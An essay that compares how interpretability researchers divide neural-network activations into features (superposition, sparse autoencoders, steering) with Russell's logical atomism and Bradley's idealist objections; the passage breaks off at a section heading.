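# Logical atomism, holism and the assumption that neural networks decompose into independent features

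## How a network's activations are divided into features

Logical atomism is Bertrand Russell's view that truths rest on facts about many distinct things, and that we reach them by analysis into simpler parts. The absolute idealists, above all F. H. Bradley, held that only the whole is fully real and that every truth about a part is defective. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often explain a network by dividing its activity into "features" and examining these one at a time. This raises the question of whether they have adopted something like Russell's view, and whether Bradley's objections hold against them.

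A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, and adds up the results. It then usually passes each sum through a simple function such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one input is its activation, and each place in the list belongs to one neuron. A layer might have 512 neurons in a small language model and many thousands in a large one.

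Researchers treat an activation as a vector, a list with one number per neuron. It can be drawn as an arrow from the origin in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. It can run along a single neuron's axis, but most directions mix many neurons in fixed proportions. Multiplying an activation and a direction entry by entry and adding the products gives a linear readout, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction. The same sum for two directions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point opposite ways. Training starts from random weights and usually takes its data in random order. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices, so two training runs can differ only in their seed.

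### Why researchers want separate parts

An activation has too many possible values to understand by examining each one. Even if each of 512 neurons had only two settings, there would be 2^512 combinations, a number with 155 digits. In June 2022 Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared the problem to understanding a compiled computer program without its source code. The memory of a running program is also a huge list of numbers, which an engineer divides into variables before working out what each one stands for. Olah concluded that activations must likewise be divided into "independently understandable pieces", and suggested that features might be the independent units into which a representation decomposes. He thought arbitrary mixtures should not count as features. A detector for cars, for example, seemed to him importantly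 different from a detector for cars and cats.

Dividing a network's activations into features would let researchers write a few thousand descriptions, one for each feature, instead of an impossibly long catalogue of activation patterns. This works only if what a researcher learns about a feature by itself stays roughly true when other features are present. Because it depends on this condition, the method starts to look like a philosophical commitment as well as an engineering convenience.

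In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) state that the aim is to "decompose a neural network and study its parts in isolation". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for the mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. In the procedure they describe, researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test them. When a test fails, they revise either the hypothesis or the division. Because the division is provisional and the researchers also study interactions, this position is more modest than "in isolation" suggests.

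### From neurons to directions

The obvious way to divide a network's activations is by neuron. Around 2020, in the "Circuits" research programme, Olah and others described image networks as compositions of interpretable features. Some neurons in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to respond to one thing, such as a curve, but many did not. One responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Other components of the architecture are no better as units. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, are also polysemantic, and that some representations may span several layers.

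Researchers therefore shifted their unit of analysis from the neuron to the direction. Older work on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, had already suggested this. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if there were a direction for gender that no single neuron carries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of different cats, which all produce activations far along directions such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", so these activations lie in one region of the space.

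The linear representation hypothesis turns this into a formula. In the notation of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, with M for the number of features:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here x is an input, f(x) is its activation, each a is the direction of one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in x. Only a few of the z's are above zero for any one input, which researchers call sparsity, because each text is about very few of the things that texts can be about. The hypothesis has a strong form, in which all features are directions, and a weak form, in which some are.

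The strengths in the formula can depend on the input in very complicated ways, and only the last step, from strengths to activation, is a plain sum. Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on which feature one looks for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on records of the board game Othello, which Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. Linear readouts for black against white stones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but readouts for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. The activations did represent the board linearly, but in terms that the researchers had not tried first. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is testable only when it specifies a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of data. Few papers specify all four. By their count,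 2 new papers used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, and 447 did in 2025.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the explanation that most of the field adopted, called superposition. A network can store extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly, and the overlap causes little interference if the features are rarely active together.

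The smallest case worth working through has three features in a plane. Put their directions at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Now give the active features strength 1, add up their directions, and take a linear readout along each of the three.

| Active features | Activation | Readouts | After clipping negatives to zero |
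|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the other two readouts are negative when they should be zero, and a ReLU removes this error completely. With features 1 and 2 equally active, only their readouts are positive, but each is half the correct value. Doubling every readout would fix this case but make the active feature's readout too large in the first. If feature 2 were more than twice as strong as feature 1, the ReLU would set feature 1's readout to zero. With all three features equally active, their directions cancel, so the activation is the same as if none were active. Researchers call these errors interference. Because each feature's readout depends on which others are active, the features look independent only if they are rarely active together.

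Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list, with a ReLU at the end. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on inputs where all the features were usually active represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, superposition never improved the network's performance.

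How far can this go? Garg and colleagues prove that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but that the price depends on how the features are to be read. Suppose that at most k features are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, the number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to k. If each feature must be available to a linear readout, it grows roughly with the square of k. They also correct a common picture of what "separate" requires. The direction along which a network writes a feature need not be the direction along which one reads it, and what has to be nearly at right angles is the reading direction of one feature and the writing directions of the others. Two features can be written along strongly overlapping directions and still be read without error, if there are dimensions enough to tilt the readouts. (For three features in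 a plane there are not.)

The results above come from mathematics and toy networks. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise in other ways. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network assigns all its probability to one word when A is present and divides it among three otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always divides its probability between two words, and the loss is about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the neuron that mixes two features, even though no feature directions overlap.

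Interference may also limit how much of a network researchers can explain part by part. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series where Elhage, Bricken and their colleagues at the AI company Anthropic publish, suggests that researchers may be able to explain a whole network mechanistically only if they can ignore the connections that come from interference. Its writers thought this likely but not certain.

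### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, someone still has to find them. Older methods such as principal component analysis cannot list more directions than there are dimensions, so they are of no use against superposition. The usual tool since 2023 is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation and computes a strength for every entry in a large dictionary of directions: a linear readout, plus an offset, with negatives clipped to zero. Its decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its strength and adds them all up, which is the formula of the linear representation hypothesis over again. Training lowers the sum of two terms:

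(distance between original and rebuilt activation)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The dictionary directions must have length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink all the strengths, lengthen all the directions to match, and reduce the penalty without using fewer entries. A simpler variant keeps only the k largest strengths for each input, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

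Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron. By 2024 Templeton and colleagues had extracted millions of latents from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

The training objective rewards a sparse and accurate description of the network's activations, regardless of what the network does with them. A latent may therefore match something the network uses, or it may be a by-product of the compression. The descriptions are also less accurate than researchers would like. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an autoencoder with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Autoencoders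 that differ only in their random seed can also learn substantially different latents.

To label a latent, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, or have a language model do so. They can then test whether the label predicts the latent's behaviour on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a good score on this test shows that the label separates the contexts where the latent is active from those where it is not, but doesn't show whether the latent plays any part in producing the output. Such scores can even be high on random structure.

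### Steering and ablation

Researchers test whether a direction affects a network's output by changing the activation along that direction and running the rest of the network. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction, while ablation removes the direction's contribution. In the best-known case of steering, Templeton and colleagues strengthened a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers turned to the bridge.

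Interventions matter because a readout can recover information that the network never uses. Joshi and colleagues cite the language model BERT, from which a linear readout recovers parts of speech with more than 97 per cent accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such readouts rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish forming a representation from using it, and ask for different evidence of each.

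Successful interventions also have limits as evidence. Researchers have found a direction they can use to make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show that the model represents refusal only there, or that the direction fully explains how the model refuses.

### What "feature" means now

The word "feature" has never had an agreed definition. Olah found it "surprisingly hard" to define in 2022, and Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions that same year without committing to any. Papers from 2025 and 2026 have mostly responded by classifying how the word is used. Joshi and colleagues list four uses: a neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a diagram of the parts that produce some behaviour). They report that the dictionary entry is the dominant use, and *When the Coffee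 Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts it explicitly. Joshi and colleagues themselves prefer a purely geometric definition, in which a feature is any subspace of the representation and its meaning is a separate question. Barez and colleagues include meaning in their definition, describing a feature as a geometric structure, not necessarily a straight line, that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects its expression.

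Much of the confusion arises because "feature" can mean either a thing in the world or the thing in the network that represents it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls these the content sense and the vehicle sense. Garg and colleagues use the content sense, in which features are functions of a text, such as whether it is about dogs, and would exist without language models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" only for the pattern in the input that a layer encodes, and has separate terms for its direction and strength. Many researchers, including Sharkey and colleagues, now call a dictionary entry a "latent" to leave open whether it matches a feature.

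Distinguishing latents from features helps in comparing these researchers with Russell. Anyone can produce a list of latents by training an autoencoder, but the statement that a network is made of features is about the network itself. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They declined to choose, though they took the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign that features exist beyond any one model.

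## What Russell's logical atomism claims

Russell's logical atomism is partly a doctrine about what the world consists of and partly a method of analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism* explains. A philosopher can use the method without accepting the doctrine. Russell kept to the method all his life but loosened the doctrine several times. The question about features that Bricken and colleagues left open similarly has two sides.

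Russell (1872–1970) came to philosophy through mathematics. He was a follower of Bradley for some years but broke with him around 1898, largely over whether relations between separate things are real. He introduced the name "logical atomism" in Paris in March 1911, in the lecture *Analytic Realism*. He told his audience that the atoms were purely logical. They need not last through time or occupy points in space, so they are not found by splitting matter into smaller pieces. His fullest statement of the view is *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, eight lectures he gave in London in 1918. There he described his chief thesis as "the legitimacy of analysis", against philosophers who thought that dividing a thing in thought falsifies it. He restated the view in the essay *Logical Atomism* (1924).

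### Analysis as a method

Russell's analysis has two stages. A philosopher starts from a body of beliefs that is roughly right but vague or untidy, and works backwards to the smallest stock of undefined concepts and basic principles behind it. The philosopher then rebuilds the original beliefs from that stock.

Russell's model for analysis was the work done on arithmetic. Giuseppe Peano had derived arithmetic from three concepts (zero, successor and natural number) and five principles. Gottlob Frege then defined numbers as classes, so that the number three is the class of all trios. In *Principia Mathematica* (first edition 1910–1913), Russell and Alfred North Whitehead showed how to do without classes as well. Although the axioms come first in such a system, we are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than of the logical principles behind it, and Russell held that we accept the principles largely because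 they have such consequences. An analysis must therefore be checked against the truths it started from. In 1924 Russell required every proposition of a science to survive analysis, though its terms might take on new meanings.

Russell thought that analysing an everyday sentence produces a precise one that no speaker had in mind. One of his examples was "There are a number of people in this room at this moment". Nobody in the room would doubt it, but analysing it requires settling what a room, a person and a moment are. The resulting sentence is easier to doubt than the original, because only one very specific state of things could make it true, while many different facts could make the vague original true.

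### "The King of France is bald"

Russell's best-known analysis concerns phrases of the form "the so-and-so". Grammatically, "The King of France is bald" looks like a sentence that gives one quality to one thing. France has no king, so it is hard to say what that thing is. In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903) Russell had held that everything we can mention must have being of some kind, even chimeras and the Homeric gods. Two years later, Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, found a way to avoid this. In modern symbols his analysis reads:

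∃x (x is King of France & ∀y (y is King of France ⊃ y = x) & x is bald)

Here ∃x means "there is something, x, such that", ∀y means "for everything, y", and ⊃ means "if … then". The formula means that something is King of France, nothing else is, and that thing is bald. The first part is false, so the whole sentence is false, and we can understand it without assuming that a King of France exists in some sense. The formula has symbols for France, the relation of being king of a country, and baldness, but no part of it corresponds to the phrase "the King of France". Russell called such a phrase an incomplete symbol, because it contributes to the meaning of a sentence without standing for anything by itself.

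The analysis also solves a puzzle about the sentence's denial. "The King of France is not bald" seems as false as the original, yet a sentence and its denial cannot both be false. If "not" applies to the whole formula, the sentence is the original's denial and is true. If "not" applies only to "bald", the sentence claims that France has a king and he has hair, which is false but not the original's denial.

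Russell applied the same treatment to things that exist, such as the London street Piccadilly. He argued that defining Piccadilly would mean referring to the various material objects that occupy a certain part of the earth's surface at different times, which makes it a series of classes rather than the single thing its name suggests. He regarded series and classes as "logical fictions", convenient ways of talking about their members. He therefore concluded that the fact behind "Piccadilly is a pleasant street" has no constituent corresponding to the word "Piccadilly", even though such a label can be very useful and appear in many true sentences.

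### Atomic facts

If streets and people disappear under analysis, something else must make sentences about them true, and Russell held that facts do this. The simplest are atomic facts, in which one thing has a quality ("This is white") or several things stand in a relation ("This is to the left of that", "A gives B to C"). "This" refers to the patch one sees when looking at a piece of chalk, not to the chalk, which is itself complex. Russell used the word "particulars" for the things that have these qualities or stand in these relations. In Paris he had counted both particulars and universals, such as whiteness or diversity, among the atoms.

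Russell defines a particular in purely logical terms, and only observation can establish which particulars there are. Ordinary names don't show this, because a name like "Socrates" is short for a description such as "the master of Plato". Practically the only true names are words like "this", when used for something present to the speaker at that moment. A language that had one word for each simple object and built everything else from those words would show the structure of every fact. Russell admitted that it would be long-winded, largely private to one speaker and useless for daily life.

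The first of Russell's two strong claims about particulars is that each is self-subsistent, so that any one of them "might happen to be the whole universe". This independence is only logical. In Paris Russell had already said that the existence of a simple thing may depend causally on other things, and that the patches of colour we see depend in this way on both the object and the observer. Atomism therefore allows atoms to affect one another causally. Removing one might change all the others without contradicting anything Russell said.

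The second claim is about meaning. Russell held that to understand the name of a particular, one needs only to be acquainted with that particular, and learning further facts about it adds nothing to one's understanding of the name. By 1924 he held that only names have meaning in isolation, and that symbols for qualities and relations do not. The proper symbol for yellow is therefore "x is yellow", where "x" marks the gap for the name of a yellow thing, rather than the word "yellow" alone.

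### Building the other truths

Russell called sentences built with "or", "and" or "if" molecular, and held that no separate facts correspond to them. "Socrates is mortal or Socrates is still living" is true or false because of two facts, one for each half. The truth of a molecular sentence depends only on the truth of its parts, and one connective is enough to build all such sentences. If p/q means "p and q are not both true", then p/p means "p is false", p/(q/q) means "if p then q", and (p/p)/(q/q) means "p or q". Belief reports do not fit this scheme, because whether someone believes p does not depend only on whether p is true. Russell treated them as involving a further form of fact.

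Negation gave Russell more trouble. If "Socrates is alive" is false, something must make it false, and Russell was inclined to accept that there are negative facts, such as the fact that Socrates is not alive. When he argued for them at Harvard, he recalled, "it nearly produced a riot". Raphael Demos, who was there, proposed avoiding them by taking "This chalk is not red" to mean that some true proposition, such as "This chalk is white", is incompatible with "This chalk is red". Russell replied that this only replaces one odd kind of fact with another, because it makes incompatibility a basic feature of the world, and incompatibility holds between propositions, never between facts. He asked his listeners not to be dogmatic about it. According to Patterson's *The Logical Structure of Russell's Negative Facts*, Russell later denied that negative facts exist.

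General truths also require more than atomic facts. Suppose that a, b and c are all the things there are and that each of them has a certain quality. The three atomic facts do not imply that everything has the quality, because they leave open whether there is a fourth thing. The inference also requires the fact that a, b and c are all the things there are, so Russell concluded that there are general facts as well as atomic ones. Even the strongest statement of his atomism, in the second edition of *Principia Mathematica*, depends on a truth about the whole collection of atomic propositions. Russell claims there that logic can in theory deliver every other truth from all true atomic propositions "together with the fact that they are all".

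### Constructions in place of necessary connections

Russell's method includes a maxim about which apparent things to analyse further, which he stated in 1924: "Wherever possible, substitute constructions out of known entities for inferences to unknown entities." For example, if several rods are equally long, every true sentence about "the length of rod x" stays true when that phrase is replaced with "the group of all rods as long as x". There is then no need to infer that the rods also share a quality called length.

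Russell took "neat logical properties" as a sign that a supposed entity should be replaced by a logical construction. For example, two pieces of matter cannot be in the same place at once, and one piece cannot be in two places at once. He thought the world is really made of events, which overlap endlessly, and that a piece of matter is everything that happens along a certain track through space and time. Physicists draw these tracks so that they never cross, because that makes the laws of physics easier to state. On this view, matter is impenetrable by definition, and the only empirical part is that the definition is convenient.

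The maxim bears directly on independence. "3 > 2" and "3 < 2" look like simple relational statements, but the first is necessary and the second impossible. Once we define the numbers as classes, neither statement is atomic, and logic alone explains why they exclude each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Russell as offering the methodological rule that apparently simple things need more analysis when they have necessary connections that logic does not explain. Colours are a difficult case, since red and blue look simple but exclude each other.

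The rule is fruitful, but it also lets atomists dismiss counterexamples. Whenever two supposed atoms turn out to depend on each other, the atomist can answer that they were not atoms. Russell limited the maxim to subjects with "a moderately advanced science", because otherwise the logician does not know what to construct. Even physics had recently replaced geometrical points with events at a point and an instant, so he concluded that constructions in psychology could only be provisional.

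### What Russell left open

Most people associate atomism with the doctrine that analysis ends in things with no parts, called simples. Russell believed this but never proved it. When a listener in 1918 asked whether complex things must consist of simple ones, he answered that he thought so, but that "it might be that analysis could go on forever". In 1924 he called it obvious that whatever is complex consists of simples. In the same paragraph he admitted that nobody experiences simples as such. He said that we infer them "as the limit of analysis", and that greater logical skill might let us do without them.

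Russell had good reason for caution. We can know that a thing is complex by finding a single part, but to know that it is simple we would have to know that it has no parts, including undiscovered ones. Stephen Mumford, in his notes to the anthology *Russell on Metaphysics* (2003), adds that in physics one supposedly simple particle after another turned out to have parts. He suggests that relative atoms are enough, meaning things that are simple compared with what they compose, even if they have parts themselves.

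Russell had reached much the same position by 1922, when he wrote that "simpler" would be a better word than "simple". He said that finding the constituents of a complex thing advances our knowledge even if the constituents are complex too. In 1948 he defined the "relatively simple" as whatever we do not know to be complex. Results about such things still hold if we later discover that the things have parts, provided nobody has claimed that they have none. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) called the question of whether analysis reaches simples "unnecessary".

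Russell was no firmer about whether atomic facts are independent. In 1911 he said that simple *things* are logically independent, but it is a further step to say that no atomic *fact* implies or excludes another. In 1914 he wrote that one atomic fact might perhaps be inferable from another, though he did not believe it. By 1936 he was mocking the claim of complete independence as one that "no one in fact holds". One possible interpretation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that facts about different particulars are independent, while two facts about the same particular may not be. On that weaker reading, "a is red" can exclude "a is blue" consistently with atomism. But the same article points out that his maxim about constructions would lead one to expect complete independence, though he never quite asserted it.

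Russell also did not insist on a single correct analysis. "This is red" seems to attribute a quality to a thing. One could instead pick a standard red object and say "This has the same colour as that", which replaces the quality with a relation. In 1918 Russell saw no logical or empirical objection to this, but no particular point in it either. The two versions preserve the same truths but differ in whether a quality or a relation is basic. Replacing a relation with qualities often fails. "A is greater than B" cannot mean that A and B share a quality, or that they differ in one, because either claim would still be true if A and B were swapped.

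### The *Tractatus* and the broom

Many of the firmer doctrines now called logical atomism come from Ludwig Wittgenstein, Russell's former pupil. Russell said his 1918 lectures were largely explaining Wittgenstein's ideas. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), a book of numbered remarks, Wittgenstein holds that every proposition has exactly one complete analysis (3.25). The analysis ends in elementary propositions, which combine names of absolutely simple objects. No elementary proposition can contradict another (4.211) or be inferred from another (5.134).

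Wittgenstein also had a reason that Russell lacked for thinking that analysis must end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism* (2004) reconstructs it from his remark that a defined sign gets its meaning from the signs that define it (3.261). If an unanalysed proposition gets its sense from its analysis, and the analysis never ends, the proposition never gets a sense. Since our sentences do have sense, analysis must stop somewhere. Russell had no need to accept the premise that an unanalysed proposition gets its sense from its analysis, because he thought we could understand vague sentences perfectly well before analysing them.

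In an early notebook, Wittgenstein gave a rule for analysing statements about complex things. To say that a complex consisting of a in relation R to b has a property is to say that a has it, that b has it, and that a stands in R to b. The rule works for "is in England" but fails for "weighs exactly four pounds", because the parts of a four-pound object do not each weigh four pounds. Wittgenstein probably meant the rule only as an illustration.

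In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein turned against this picture. In section 60 he asks whether someone who says that a broom is in the corner really means that the broomstick is there, that the brush is there, and that the stick is fixed in the brush. The old rule would give this analysis, but it is hard to believe that anyone means it. Elsewhere in the book he questioned whether "simple" has a single sense and whether analysis has a final state.

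The broom example is a serious problem for the *Tractatus*, where analysis is supposed to give a proposition's sense. It is less of a problem for Russell, who offered his analyses as replacements for ordinary sentences, not as reports of what speakers mean. He would still have to show that the sentence about the stick and brush is better for some purpose. It clearly is better for someone repairing the broom, though not for someone asking where the broom is.

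### The claims, in strong and weak forms

Logical atomism is therefore a group of claims that one can accept or reject separately. Russell defended the sixth, about external relations, against Bradley.

1. Analysis. Strong form: we can restate every truth about a complex thing as truths about its parts and their relations, and lose nothing. Weak form: finding the parts of a complex thing advances our knowledge of it.
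2. Simple units. Strong form: analysis ends in things that have no parts. Weak form: at each stage of analysis some things are simple relative to what they compose, and they may have parts of their own.
3. One correct analysis. Strong form, from the *Tractatus*: every proposition has exactly one complete analysis. Weak form: some analyses are better than others, but several may preserve the same truths.
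4. Atomic facts as the basis. Strong form: all truths follow by logic from the atomic facts, once we add that these are all of them. Weak form: atomic facts are the simplest facts, but the world also contains others, such as negative or general ones.
5. Logical independence. Strong form, from the *Tractatus*: no atomic fact implies or excludes another. Weak form: facts about different things do not imply or exclude one another. Both forms allow any amount of causal dependence, so the claim that parts *act* independently goes beyond either.
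6. External relations. Strong form: a thing can stand in any of its relations without having anything within it that corresponds to the relation. Weak form: we cannot reduce every relation to qualities of the things related, or of the whole they form.
7. Meaning in isolation. Strong form: every simple symbol has its meaning by itself. Weak form: names of particular things do, but words for qualities and relations have meaning only as parts of possible sentences. The *Tractatus* rejects even the weak form, since Wittgenstein held that a name has meaning only in the context of a proposition (3.3).

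## The idealists' case that nothing is intelligible alone, and Russell's answer

Russell developed his view of relations in opposition to F. H. Bradley (1846–1924), the most famous of the British Idealists, a group that came to prominence late in the nineteenth century. Bradley held that there is one reality, which he called the Absolute, and that the many separate things we seem to meet are only appearances of it. He rests much of his case for this view on two short chapters of *Appearance and Reality* (1893), where he argues that we cannot make sense of qualities or relations, whether we take them together or apart.

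### The lump of sugar

Bradley begins with a lump of sugar, which is white, hard and sweet. The lump is not any one of these qualities, since sweetness by itself is neither white nor hard. It is not merely the three qualities side by side either, because they somehow form one lump. Yet we find nothing in the lump besides its qualities. It seems natural, then, to say that the lump is its qualities standing in a certain relation, so we need to know what a relation is.

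Suppose the relation belongs to one of the qualities, so that whiteness "is" in relation with hardness. Whiteness is not the same thing as being in relation with hardness, so "is" looks wrong, and Bradley thinks that changing it to "has" only renames the difficulty. In general, he argues, if we ascribe to a thing something different from it, we call it what it is not, and if we ascribe something no different, we say nothing. Ascribing the relation to both qualities together doesn't help, he thinks, because neither has it alone. Several interpreters think Bradley is using "is" to mean "is identical with". If so, this part of the argument is weak, because "Sugar is sweet" does not claim that sugar and sweetness are the same thing.

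The remaining option is to treat the relation as a further thing, more or less independent of the qualities. Call whiteness A, hardness B and their relation C. Bradley argues that this starts a regress:

- A and B need C to join them.
- A, B and C need a new relation, D, to join them.
- A, B, C and D need another, E, and so on without end.

Nothing joins the qualities at any stage of the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley's Regress* (2017), by Katarina Perovic, traces the regress to the assumption that a relation independent of its terms (the things it relates) cannot join them. Bradley gives no argument for this assumption, but he holds that a relation must have a foundation within its terms and that there must be a whole that includes them.

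Bradley uses this idea to explain why some qualities exclude one another. A thing can have both a colour and a smell, but it cannot have two colours in the same place. The conflict disappears if the two colours are side by side in space. On this account, relations are the form that a whole takes when it contains differences that would otherwise contradict each other.

### Qualities and relations, together and apart

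In the next chapter, Bradley argues that qualities need relations. If A and B are two qualities, they must differ. If the difference lies outside them, it is a relation between them. If it lies inside A, then A contains both its own character and its difference from B, and those two must be related within A. One could object that A and B simply differ, and that only our comparing them brings in a relation. Bradley replies that we never find a quality except by singling it out from something else, so anyone who believes in qualities apart from that act has to prove it. He grants that a creature's whole life might be one unbroken feeling, but he says that such a life would contain no qualities, because nothing in it would stand out from anything else.

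Bradley argues that adding relations does not make qualities any more intelligible. A related quality, A, must already be something in order to enter the relation, yet it also owes its distinctness to the relation. He treats these as two aspects of A, which we can call a and α. Only a relation could hold a and α together, so each must also both support a relation and result from one. Each therefore splits in the same way, and the process, which he calls fission, never stops.

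He then makes the same case about relations. A relation without terms is "mere verbiage". If a relation is nothing to its terms, it does not relate them, and if it is something to them, a further link must connect it to each one. That link also has two ends, which need links of their own. Bradley concludes that all thinking that relies on things and relations gives us appearance, not truth, though he calls it a "most necessary" practical compromise.

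Perovic questions two of these steps. Bradley never explains why a relation should rest on a separate part of a quality rather than on the entire quality, or why whiteness and sweetness need a relation to make them different when they could differ simply by being what they are. Perovic suggests that Bradley may have started from an undifferentiated whole, in which any difference would need explaining. That would make sense of the argument, but it would also assume its conclusion. The regress of links survives these criticisms better than the fission argument does, because everyone who believes in relations still has to explain what distinguishes two related things from the same two things and a relation that does not join them.

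### Whether analysis falsifies

If things are what they are only through their relations, describing one thing alone leaves out part of what it is. Bradley had come close to this view ten years earlier, in *The Principles of Logic* (1883), where he argued that every judgement separates what is not separate in reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Herbert Bradley* (1996), by Stewart Candlish and Pierfrancesco Basile, gives the example of "Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon", which detaches the general from his army and the river from its location.

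According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this led some in the idealist tradition to the slogan "analysis is falsification". Suppose a man, a, is the father of b and the son of c. If his relations belong to his nature, nobody fully understands him without knowing both facts and all his other relations. But when we judge that he is the father of b, we consider him only as the father of b, and when we judge that he is the son of c, only as the son of c. Strictly speaking, then, the two judgements are not about the same a.

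This argument has two difficulties. We can infer from the two judgements that c is a grandparent of b only if both are about the same man. An idealist can reply that they concern two aspects of him, but would then be conceding that we can identify the man without knowing all his relations. The argument also treats omitting something as denying it. The sentence about Caesar leaves out his army without implying that he crossed alone.

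Bradley's more modest version of the charge is much harder to answer. Suppose a scientist shows that A is always followed by b, whether A is accompanied by c, d or e. Bradley accepts that the scientist may then ignore the differences between c, d and e. But the experiment has not shown that A could exist or act alone, because something always accompanied it. Similarly, if steering one feature of a network has the same effect across many texts, this shows that the effect does not depend on which of those texts the network is reading. It does not show that the feature would do anything without the rest of the network.

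### Joachim's theory of truth

Harold Joachim, another British Idealist, developed these ideas into a theory of truth in *The Nature of Truth* (1906). Russell replied in *The Monistic Theory of Truth* (1906–7, reprinted in *Philosophical Essays*, 1910). Joachim identified truth with the coherence of a "significant whole", in which all the elements "reciprocally involve one another". Joachim held that only a complete and all-inclusive experience could be such a whole, and that human knowledge never is. Even "2 + 2 = 4" is therefore only partly true by itself. This is somewhat plausible for arithmetic, since someone who accepted that sum and rejected every other would hardly understand it.

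Russell first applies the theory to itself. If no partial truth is quite true, then the statement that no partial truth is quite true is not quite true either. Idealists were willing to accept something like this, and Bradley wrote that even absolute truth seems in the end to be erroneous. But Russell adds that the error might be in the part of the theory that its conclusions depend on, so until we correct the premises, we do not know whether they would still support those conclusions.

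He also argues that, on this theory, a whole cannot have parts. If "a is part of W" is not quite true, then W is not quite a whole made of parts. If every part involves the whole, each part is as complex as the whole, so saying that a is part of W is no better than saying that W is part of a.

Russell's most damaging objection concerns Joachim's account of error, on which a person is in error when they take a partial truth for the unqualified truth. Russell compares someone fully confident that Bishop Stubbs used to wear episcopal gaiters with an idealist who says that the bishop was hanged for murder, while remembering that every such statement is only partly true. On Joachim's account, the first person is in error and the second is not. A jury could not use this account to tell a right verdict from a wrong one. Coherence alone would not help either, because a good novel can be as coherent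 as the truth. Joachim appeals to experience to show that only one system can be complete. Russell answers that experience could show this only by giving us particular truths, such as how the bishop died, and that these must be true in the ordinary sense.

Bradley's theory that truth comes in degrees is a partial answer. As Candlish and Basile explain, he could say that "7 is greater than 3" is much truer than "oxygen is lighter than hydrogen", though still not fully true. But to measure how true a statement is, we would have to compare it with the Absolute, which, in Bradley's view, thought cannot grasp. So in practice we still have to rank statements by checking them against ordinary facts, as Russell said.

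### Why "taller than" does not reduce to properties

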